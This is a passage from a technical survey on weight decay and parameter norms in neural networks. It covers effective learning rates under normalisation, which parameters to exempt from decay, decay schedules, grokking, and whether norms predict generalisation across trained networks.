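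The norm of w settles where growth and decay balance. Changing only the length of w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras every step lengthens it. Let g be the gradient's size when ‖w‖ = 1. A step adds η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting these equal gives

$$\|w\|^4=\frac{\eta\,g^2}{2\lambda},\qquad \eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{g}$$

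*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same effective rate, √(2ηλ). Van Laarhoven printed √(η/λ), which must be a slip, since dividing η by his equilibrium value of ‖w‖² gives √(ηλ). With g = 1:

| Learning rate | Decay coefficient | Norm at equilibrium | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 3.16 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.78 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

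If the third run starts from weights 3.16 times smaller than the first run's, the two runs compute the same function at every step, but their norms differ by a factor of 3.16 throughout. The norm of a normalised layer therefore reflects the training settings, not the function. Weight decay still helps because without it the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

Van Laarhoven checked this on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Test error was roughly constant along lines of constant effective learning rate, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ. When he rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every step, λ made almost no difference unless it was large.

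A similar balance appears in language models. Under AdamW with learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, if the updates to a weight are mostly noise of size about η, the weight's typical size settles at √(η/2λ). Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) checked this prediction on OLMo 2, an open language model, in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*. With η near 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the predicted size is about 0.044. The typical size of entries in the main weight matrices stayed between 0.80 and 0.98 times that value from step 70,000 to step 300,000 of training.

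The argument is exact only if a normalisation layer removes the scale completely. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) points out that these connections and the placement of the normalisation layers generally break the exact invariance. In its experiments with small transformers, stronger decay still caused more frequent spikes in the loss under all five types of normalisation tested, which is expected if smaller weights mean larger effective steps. The small regression networks described earlier have no normalisation, so decay does act on the function they compute.

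### Which blocks are exempt

Many training recipes decay only the weights of linear and convolutional layers, not the biases or the gains and shifts of normalisation layers (*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, 2026). Practice differs more over embeddings, the matrix in which a language model stores one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard AdamW recipe as decaying every matrix, embeddings included, but OLMo 2 leaves them out. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 also leave them out and use a coefficient of 0.1 on their other matrices. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) instead decayed every parameter in its transformer experiments.

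Liu and colleagues found a reason to exempt embeddings from weight decay. If a token never appears in the training text, its input vector receives no gradient, and AdamW multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step. In the model OLMoE, 250 of the 251 near-zero vectors had shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻¹², the size the formula predicts. Among 291 public model repositories, 67 of the 190 with separate input and output tables contained near-zero vectors for tokens that ordinary text can produce. None of the 101 with a shared table did, because unseen tokens still receive gradients through the output side.

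These tiny vectors do little harm in most transformers, but a single one can make the gradients overflow in models that multiply their memory of earlier text by a function of the current token. When Liu and colleagues continued training one of these models on Telugu text, about 20% of the training steps did not update the weights.

Nakatsuka and Kubo tested the exemptions by training 12-layer networks like OLMo 2 on Wikipedia text, with or without weight decay on the embeddings and on the normalisation gains, using three random seeds for each combination. They then replaced the embeddings with random ones, froze everything except the input and output tables, and measured how well the network relearned them in 300 steps. The last column gives the extra loss, in nats (natural-log units), from using a learning rate suited to a network trained for fewer steps.

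| Decayed besides the main matrices | Embedding size relative to √(η/2λ) | Loss after first training | Extra loss in relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.00 | 4.354 | 0.137 |
| Gains only (as in OLMo 2) | 2.57 | 4.302 | 0.228 |
| Embeddings only | 0.96 | 4.393 | 0.007 |
| Both | 0.98 | 4.359 | 0.017 |

Decaying the embeddings made them easier to replace but raised the first loss by 0.04 to 0.06. Without decay, the embeddings kept growing, so a fixed learning rate produced smaller and smaller relative steps. Decaying the gains lowered the first loss by 0.03 to 0.05, which is evidence against routinely exempting normalisation parameters from decay. However, the networks were small, and only the gains on each block's output were decayed. Van Laarhoven's preliminary runs with batch normalisation found no difference between decaying and exempting these parameters.

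None of these experiments isolates the effect of penalising the biases. Whether to penalise them also matters in small ReLU regression networks, because a penalty on the hidden biases changes which curve has the smallest norm.

### Changing the decay during training

Apte proposed reducing the decay coefficient along with the learning rate. The argument starts from one weight with loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is lowest at w = c. Gradient descent with a constant decay coefficient gives

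$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta_t\big[a(w-c)+\lambda w\big]$$

The bracket is zero at w = ac/(a + λ), and each step multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − η_t(a + λ). If the steps are small enough and the learning rates add up to infinity, training converges to that point rather than c, wherever it starts. With a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.909 and the loss there is 0.004 instead of 0.

The proof is correct, but this limit is the ridge regression estimate, which can have a lower test error than c when the targets are noisy. Apte's objection applies where overfitting is unlikely, as in language models trained on far more tokens than they have weights.

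Apte's remedy replaces λ with λη_t/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. The pull towards zero then weakens as the learning rate falls, and w converges to c if the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Real schedules stop before w converges. In Apte's experiments the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak. In the one-weight example, that would reduce the penalty to 0.01, and w would settle at 0.990.

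The experiments used Muon, an optimiser that replaces each matrix of averaged gradients with one whose singular values all equal 1. Apte trained four language models of 73 to 932 million parameters, with a coefficient of 0.1 under both scaled and constant decay. Scaled decay gave the lower validation loss at every size, for example 2.630 against 2.675 for the largest model. It reached the constant-decay run's best loss in 22% to 29% fewer steps. In the largest model, the typical weight at the end of training was 0.16 under scaled decay and 0.029 under constant decay, so the network with larger weights predicted better. Scaled decay also removes less weight in total, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the schedule from that of using less decay.

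*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) tested a more abrupt schedule, fine-tuning an image transformer for 300 passes through the data and switching weight decay off halfway. Validation accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than with constant decay that produced similarly sparse weight matrices.

### Different decay for different layers

*Adaptive Weight Decay for Deep Neural Networks* (Nakamura and Hong, 2019) introduces AdaDecay, which gives each parameter its own decay coefficient, between 0 and 2 times a base value. Parameters whose gradients are large relative to the rest of their layer get a larger coefficient. Later work uses AdaDecay as a baseline.

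*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight decay coefficient for each weight matrix of a transformer from its singular values. Matrices dominated by a few directions, as in parts of the attention layers, get less decay than those with more even singular values. Every 500 steps, the method spreads the coefficients linearly between 0.67 times and either 3 or 5 times the base value. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, at the best of three base values for each method.

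| Parameters | No decay | Uniform decay | AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.23 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.60 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 18.62 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 16.11 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

At a billion parameters, uniform decay lowered perplexity by 1.45, and uneven decay lowered it by only another 0.11. In six repeated runs at 135 million parameters, the gap was much larger than the variation between random seeds. AdaDecay did worse than uniform decay on the two largest models.

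He and colleagues also tried setting each matrix's weight decay from its Frobenius norm. In a model with 135 million parameters, this worked better than uniform decay at the two smaller base values and worse at the largest. It worked worse than the singular-value rule at all three. So a matrix's norm was a weaker guide than the shape of its singular values to how much decay the matrix needed.

*OUIDecay* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear rule for convolutional image networks but sets the decay from the units' activity. A layer gets more decay if many of its units are active for about half of a batch, and less if most units are almost always on or almost always off. Over three seeds, the method had the lowest average validation loss in seven of eight settings, including one tie with fixed decay. On EfficientNet-B0, the loss fell from 1.27 to 1.17.

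Part of this gain may come from using more decay overall, because the rule can raise a layer's coefficient fivefold. Fixed decay at five times the base value scored 1.20 on the same network. On MobileNetV2 it scored 0.35, slightly better than the 0.36 of OUIDecay at the base value. All four networks in the study use batch normalisation, so more decay on a layer mainly raises its effective learning rate. A lower validation loss therefore does not show that the layer's function became simpler.

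## Does the norm follow test error during a training run?

In the earlier model with two weights in a row, the squared norm fell by more than three quarters after the model had fitted its data, while the function barely changed. When there are fewer examples than weights, many functions fit the data, and a slow change in the norm can move a network from one to another. Its test error may then fall long after training error has reached zero. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement grokking in 2022, after seeing it in a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number). One explanation is that weight decay gradually lowers the parameter norm, and test error falls with it. In other experiments, which don't use weight decay, the norm rises while test error falls.

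### One training example, two weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* demonstrates the effect in a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on one example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. The true function is x₁ + x₂. The training loss becomes very low after about ten steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred.

The example fixes only the sum of the weights, s = w₁ + w₂. With the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), gradient flow treats s and the difference d = w₁ − w₂ separately:

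$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-4(s-2)-2\lambda s,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=-2\lambda d$$

The sum settles within about one unit of time. The data do not affect the difference, which decays at rate 2λ. The table shows a run that starts at weights (3, 0) with λ = 0.01. Its last two columns give the test error on standard normal inputs for two possible true functions. Both functions equal 2 on the training example, so the run is the same for either one.

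| Time | Squared norm | Training error | Test error if the truth is x₁ + x₂ | Test error if the truth is 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.0001 | 4.3 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1.9 |

The norm falls throughout. If the true function is x₁ + x₂, the test error falls too. If it is 2x₁, the test error is almost zero at t = 20 and then climbs towards 2. The slow phase lowers the test error only if the smallest-norm fit is closer to the true function than the fit that training reached first.

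*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that ridge regression with more weights than examples can fit the training data early, have a high test error for a long period, and then reach a low test error. The penalty weight controls the length of the delay.

### Large initial weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explained grokking by how training and test loss depend on the norm. They trained networks at a range of fixed norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step, and recorded the losses.

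The regression experiment used a "teacher" network with random weights, five inputs, two layers of 100 tanh units and five outputs. The teacher produced the targets for 100 training and 100 test inputs, and a "student" network of the same shape learned from the training examples. The training loss was lower at larger student norms, up to about the norm of a standard initialisation, and stayed near zero above that. The test loss was lowest at about the same norm and higher on both sides. The teacher also had a standard initialisation, so the best norm was roughly the teacher's.

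A student that starts above the best norm quickly finds a nearby set of weights that fits the training data, where the gradient almost vanishes. Weight decay then shrinks the norm from its initial value w₀ as e^(−λt), so it reaches the best value w_c after a time

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}$$

At their learning rate of 0.0003, this formula predicts that halving the norm takes about 77,000 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.03 and 2,300 steps with a coefficient of 1. In the experiment, students that started at half the standard size generalised quickly with or without decay. Those that started at twice the standard size did not generalise without decay. They generalised late with a coefficient of 0.03 and sooner with a coefficient of 1. The number of steps to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay coefficient, while the number of steps to fit the training data did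 not depend on it.

These results depend on an artificial measure of accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) plotted the losses for the same task and found that training and test loss fell together throughout. The delay in test accuracy appeared with some thresholds and not with others. For example, suppose that prediction errors shrink as 1/t on the training data and 10/t on the test data. Both fall at the same relative rate from the start, but the training errors pass below 0.01 at t = 100 and the test errors only at t = 1,000.

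The evidence from modular addition is stronger because Liu and colleagues changed the norm directly. In a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, the norm rose while the network fitted the training examples, then dropped below its initial value as the network generalised. When they held the norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Later work looked for a particular norm at which grokking happens. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of the same width, with different designs and settings, grokked at similar norms, with a spread of about 15%, and interprets this as a threshold. But by then the norm was levelling off near its lowest value, so any late event would have happened at a similar norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found a closer match within one set-up. With a decay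 coefficient of 3, the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. But the norm at grokking was about 55 with a coefficient of 1 and 63 with 0.3, and it also grew with the size of the task, so a threshold found in one set-up cannot show whether a network from another will generalise.

### Two time scales

The linear example has a fast phase and a slow one. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that the same two phases occur much more generally, for gradient flow on a training loss F(w) plus (λ/2)‖w‖² as λ goes to zero.

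For any fixed length of time, the penalised run stays close to the unpenalised one, which converges to a point where the gradient of F is zero. In an over-parameterised model, such points usually form a continuous surface. Over times of order 1/λ, the weights move along this surface. Weight decay pulls them towards zero, the gradient of the data loss cancels the part of the pull that points off the surface, and the remaining part moves the weights in the direction along the surface that lowers the norm fastest. With λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, this movement takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

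The theorem has three conditions:

- F must be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The unpenalised weights must stay bounded. This excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because their weights keep growing.
- The surface must be smooth and consist of local minima, and the loss must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction that leaves it. For two weights in a row with a target of zero, the points with ab = 0 form two crossing lines, so the condition fails at the crossing.

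The slow phase need not end at the smallest norm on the surface. It approaches points where no small movement along the surface lowers the norm to first order, and these may be only local minima. Boursier and colleagues also state that their result concerns only optimisation and does not by itself imply a lower test error. They expect test error to fall because small norms often accompany good generalisation, but the second true function in the table shows that this is not guaranteed.

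Their experiments are small regression problems in which the solution with the smallest norm generalises well. In one, they generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained two factors U and V so that UVᵀ matched half of its entries. By t ≈ 1 the training loss was close to zero, and the singular values of UVᵀ were large. From t ≈ 100, all but three of them shrank towards zero, and by t ≈ 10,000 the product matched the true matrix. As in the two-layer linear networks described earlier, the smallest squared norm of two factors with a given product is twice the product's nuclear norm, so reducing the norm during the slow phase favours low-rank matrices.

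The other experiment trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units and large initial weights on ten noise-free points from a sum of three ReLUs. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, but the pattern was the same. The network fitted the points by t = 1 but predicted badly between them. Its norm began to fall around t = 1,000, and by t ≈ 100,000 it computed a much simpler curve with a lower test error.

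### Penalties on something other than the squared norm

Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, showed that the delay in grokking does not require a squared-norm penalty. Let h(w) be the penalty, λ its weight in the loss and η the learning rate. If the network can fit the training data with weights close to their starting values, it does so first. Lowering h to within a fixed tolerance of its minimum then takes a number of extra steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). If a small h goes with low test error, the network groks.

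One of their examples is a linear model with 100 weights, only five of them truly non-zero, and 30 training examples. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001. The training error fell to about 10⁻⁶, and much later the weights converged to the true ones.

The norm has to rise in this example if the weights start near zero. The first phase then ends close to the smallest-norm exact fit, and every other exact fit, including the true weights, has a larger norm. With 30 examples and 100 uncorrelated features, the squared norm of the smallest-norm fit is on average 30% of that of the true weights, so the squared norm more than triples while the test error falls to zero.

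Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues replaced the absolute-value penalty with weight decay and obtained what they call "grokking without understanding". When they started from weights of norm 10 and used a tiny penalty, the test error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, long after the model had fitted the data. But the final weights were still far from the true ones. In the directions that the data leave undetermined, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to zero without recovering the missing signal. Test error can therefore fall along with the norm even when the final model is poor.

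The outcome also depends on how the model represents its weights. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight as a product of several trainable numbers. With two factors, a squared-norm penalty acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product, as in the earlier example with a single unit, and so favours sparse weights. With more than two factors, training from large initial weights with a small squared-norm penalty led to grokking that did reach the true weights. The representation also matters in matrix completion. If the penalty acts on the entries of the matrix, the unobserved entries go to zero, because no gradient from the data opposes the penalty. If the matrix is written as a product of two factors and the penalty acts on those, the slow phase of training can recover a low-rank matrix, as in the experiment of Boursier and colleagues.

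Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The network generalised late, and its squared norm grew after it had fitted the training pairs. They also ran a regression task in which a ReLU student network learned from a ReLU teacher. For every norm penalty they tried, the delay before generalisation was longer when the product of learning rate and penalty weight was smaller.

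### Polynomial regression without any penalty

Kumar and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their network has N hidden units, output weights fixed at 1, and an overall scale α:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \varphi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$$

The target is ½(β·x)², a quadratic function of the input x along a single direction β, and the inputs are normally distributed in D dimensions. The hidden weights were trained with plain gradient descent. At first the test loss rose while the training loss fell, and the test loss came down only much later. The parameter norm increased.

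Kumar and colleagues' explanation begins with lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. Its features are then the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, fixed at their starting values. Here the derivative with respect to w_i is proportional to (1 + ε w_i·x)x. If ε is small, these features are almost linear in x, but the target is purely quadratic. The network first fits the training examples largely with a linear function, which doesn't predict the target on new inputs, so the test loss rises. Later the weights turn towards β, the features change, and the test loss falls. They call this second phase rich training, or feature learning.

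The network would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target with its initial features, but far fewer with learned features. The delay therefore appears only for intermediate amounts of data. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test loss fell together.

A larger α makes training lazier and lengthens the delay, and a small enough α removes it. A smaller ε also lengthens the delay, but it lowers the final test loss because the network has to learn better features.

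The model is simple enough to show why the norm rises. Write w̄ for the average of the hidden weight vectors and M for the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ. The output is then α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx, so the network computes the target exactly only if

$$\bar w=0,\qquad M=\frac{1}{\alpha\epsilon}\,\beta\beta^\top$$

The squared parameter norm is N times the sum of the diagonal entries of M. For a perfect network, it equals N‖β‖²/(αε). The target fixes this value, so the norm rises during training if it starts below the value and falls if it starts above. Kumar and colleagues also recommend subtracting the network's initial output from its predictions when α is large. With that subtraction, a perfect network's squared norm must be N‖β‖²/(αε) larger than it was at the start, so the norm has to rise.

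They offer a different reading of *Omnigrok*. Large initial weights make a network lazy, and so does a large output scale α. In their experiments, changing α while keeping the initial norm fixed lengthened or removed the delay in the teacher–student task and on MNIST. They see weight decay as one way of forcing a network out of the lazy phase. Features change under decay at a rate proportional to the decay coefficient λ. This also gives a delay of about 1/λ, so the delay's dependence on λ cannot distinguish their account from one based on the norm. In the transformer on modular addition, raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. The transformer still grokked even though it had left the lazy regime early, and they conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

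### A norm that grows without limit

Starting a linear network from small weights might seem enough to keep the norm small without a penalty, as it does in linear regression. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case in which it does not. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix from three of its entries:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

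The model is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow without a penalty. Every exact fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, where x is the top-left entry. If the layers start balanced, the determinant of the product never changes sign during training, and for common random initialisations it is positive half the time. When it is positive, the loss can approach zero only if |x| grows without limit, because the bottom-right entry must approach zero while its product with x stays above the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. If the loss, half the sum of squared errors, is 0.005, then |x| must be at least 8.1. At a loss of 0.00005, it must be at least 98.

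Every norm of the product matrix therefore goes to infinity, and the parameter norm grows too. Meanwhile one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix approaches rank one. Razin and Cohen concluded that a preference for low rank may describe unpenalised training better than a preference for any small norm.

Changing the bottom-right entry from 0 to 0.01 connects the example to test error. By the same argument, x is then at least 100 when the loss reaches zero. If the true matrix has rank one, its x is exactly 100. The exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm has x = 0, so the large-norm solution is much closer to the truth.

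Their proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two layers whose product starts proportional to the identity matrix. In their experiments, x also grew from other starting points, and more strongly with three or more layers.

Without a penalty, the weights grow without bound here, so the theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not apply. A squared-norm penalty keeps them bounded, because gradient flow never raises the total objective. The objective is about 1 when the weights start near zero, so with a penalty λ‖θ‖² and λ = 0.001, the squared parameter norm can never exceed about 1,000.

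### Penalised and unpenalised runs

Much of the disagreement about the norm comes from comparing runs with different penalties.

| Experiment | Penalty | Norm as the test result improves |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: modular addition | weight decay | falls |
| Boursier and colleagues: matrix completion and ReLU regression | weight decay | falls |
| Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues: modular addition | absolute weights | rises |
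| Kumar and colleagues: polynomial regression and modular addition | none | rises |

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay while the norm rose continuously. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) compares training with and without weight decay. The norm kept growing without decay, and fell or levelled off with a coefficient of 0.01.

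Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues report a case where it does. The two papers describe different stages of fitting. Under squared loss, the gradient is zero once the model reproduces every training target, so a run without a penalty stops there and its test error cannot change. In the polynomial experiment, the training loss was low but not zero when the test loss began to fall, and the remaining error drove the change in features. In the matrix-completion experiment, the network had almost no training error left, and only the penalty kept the weights changing.

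*Omnigrok* includes a regression run without weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 200 molecules to predict how easily an electric field distorts them, starting from weights three times the standard size. The test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps, which they attributed to some implicit regularisation by the training process.

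## Does the norm rank finished networks by how well they generalise?

A norm that falls along with test error during one training run may still be useless for choosing between two finished networks. To test this, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks under different settings and check whether those with smaller norms have smaller generalisation gaps. Nearly all the large studies use image classification, where the error is the share of images a network labels wrongly. The networks usually fit their training images almost perfectly, so the gap in error is close to the test error.

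### Kendall's tau on four networks

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same networks agree. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs}-\text{wrongly ordered pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.5 means a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order.

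Suppose four networks differ only in weight decay and learning rate:

| Network | Weight decay | Learning rate | Parameter norm | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | strong | low | 10 | 5% |
| B | strong | high | 12 | 4% |
| C | weak | low | 20 | 9% |
| D | weak | high | 22 | 8% |

The norm puts four of the six pairs in the right order and gets A–B and C–D wrong, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, a weak positive correlation. All four correct pairs compare strong with weak decay, and weak decay raises both the norm and the gap in this example. A–B and C–D compare learning rates at the same decay, so choosing the learning rate with the smaller norm would give the larger gap in both pairs.

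Jiang and colleagues corrected for this by computing tau separately for each training setting, comparing networks that differ only in that setting, and then averaging over the settings. In the example, tau is 1 for weight decay and −1 for the learning rate, so the average is 0. Jiang and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. In their collection of networks, it would have a pooled tau of 0.36 but a per-setting average of 0.11.

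### Jiang and colleagues' 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because after a fixed number of passes through the data the losses would have differed, and those differences alone would have predicted part of the generalisation gap. Four more repetitions and a run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave similar results.

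The table shows tau for five of the paper's more than 40 measures. Spectral complexity is a bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms. Sharpness, unlike the others, describes how easily changes to the weights raise the training error. The version in the table measures the smallest change, scaled to each weight's size, that noticeably raises this error.

| Setting that varies | Parameter norm | Distance from initialisation | Spectral complexity | Path norm | Sharpness |
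|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | −0.32 | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.52 | −0.83 | −0.76 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | −0.72 | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.19 | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | −0.67 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average over settings | 0.05 | −0.34 | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
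| All networks pooled | 0.07 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gave an average of 0.49 and a pooled value of 0.71.

The parameter norm was slightly better than guessing, with a tau of 0.07, which means that it put about 46% of the pairs in the wrong order. Dropout lowered the score most. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but in these networks it increased the norm. Without the dropout row, the norm's average tau would be 0.15. For width, the norm and the plain parameter count both had a tau of −0.17, which suggests that the norm rose with width mainly because wider networks have more weights to add up.

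Networks that ended further from their starting weights tended to generalise better, although several theories predict the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was responsible, since it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. But the same pattern held among networks trained without weight decay. Spectral complexity ranked the networks in nearly the reverse of the correct order when depth varied, and its tau was negative for every other setting too. The generalisation gap is provably below a bound of this kind, but in these experiments networks with larger bounds usually had smaller gaps.

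The parameter norm also added little to one sharpness measure, which divides the norm by the largest change to the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Dropping the norm and using only the size of the change made no significant difference.

They also ran a conditional-independence test to check whether a measure still carries information about the gap once the training settings are known. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the larger measure and which had the larger gap. They then calculated how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second, given the values of up to two settings. A measure's score is the lowest figure over all choices of those settings.

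| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0001 |
| Parameter norm | 0.004 |
| Distance from initialisation | 0.013 |
| Path norm | 0.024 |
| Spectral complexity | 0.036 |
| Sharpness | 0.054 |

Spectral complexity scores well here because it consistently ranks networks in the wrong order, and the score ignores the direction of the relationship. Most of the information it provides is about depth. The parameter norm adds almost no information about generalisation once the settings are known. Even a high score would not prove that a measure affects generalisation, because the test fixes at most two of the seven settings and another setting could still affect both the measure and generalisation.

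### The worst case instead of the average

A measure that is right for nine kinds of change and always wrong for a tenth has a good average score, but it misleads anyone who makes the tenth change. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. They scored 24 measures by their worst case, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes.

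Each comparison involved two configurations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two against three. Ten networks were trained from different random seeds for each configuration, giving 100 pairs with one network from each. The sign-error is the fraction of these pairs for which the measure predicted the wrong direction of change. It is 0 for a perfect measure, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. The parameter norm's average in the study by Jiang and colleagues corresponds to a sign-error of 0.47.

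None of the 24 measures had a better worst case than a coin flip. Each of them was wrong for every pair of seeds in at least one comparison. This counts no more against norms than against the other measures, and one bad comparison is enough to fail, so the results for individual settings are more informative:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the amount of data grew. The exceptions included the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which sometimes rose with more data, mostly in small networks such as those with depth 2 and width 8.
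- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst case close to 1, but changing the width hardly changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than random noise.

The learning-rate result conflicts with the earlier table, where sharpness did best and two of the norm-based measures had strongly negative values. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies used different networks. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, the ranges of the settings differed, and they pooled two datasets. The earlier study also kept comparisons where the difference was within random noise, which makes its figures for width especially doubtful. How well a norm ranks networks therefore depends on which networks are compared.

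### Measures that move when the test error does not

Zhang and Louis, who showed how strongly the path norm of ResNet-50 depends on the optimiser, also tested many measures for this kind of instability. They trained three image networks on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then paired runs that had the same data and architecture and test errors within one percentage point of each other, and calculated the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair.

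| Measure | Typical factor between runs with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight | 1.3 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | about 10²⁰ |

For the parameter norm, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 3.5 across the six combinations of data and architecture. Most of the spread came from the choice of optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule, since the differences between these settings were larger than those between random seeds.

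This score needs careful interpretation because it favours measures that stay constant. The parameter count is the same for every run of one architecture, so it is perfectly stable but can't rank those runs. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone is not enough. A factor of 2.4 would be harmless if the norms of good and bad networks differed by a factor of 100, but the score does not include that comparison.

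Their other tests examined how the measures change during training and with the difficulty of the task. After ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy on FashionMNIST, its parameter norm and distance from initialisation kept growing under Adam but stayed level under gradient descent with momentum, while the test error changed little in either run. They suggest that the growth occurs because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the outputs grow, even when every label is already right. Squared loss can't fall further once the fit is exact, so this cause of growth would stop there.

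Another test replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the task harder and should raise a complexity measure. With a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels. With a rate of 0.001, it was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as that share increased. Both runs used momentum and the same 10,000 images.

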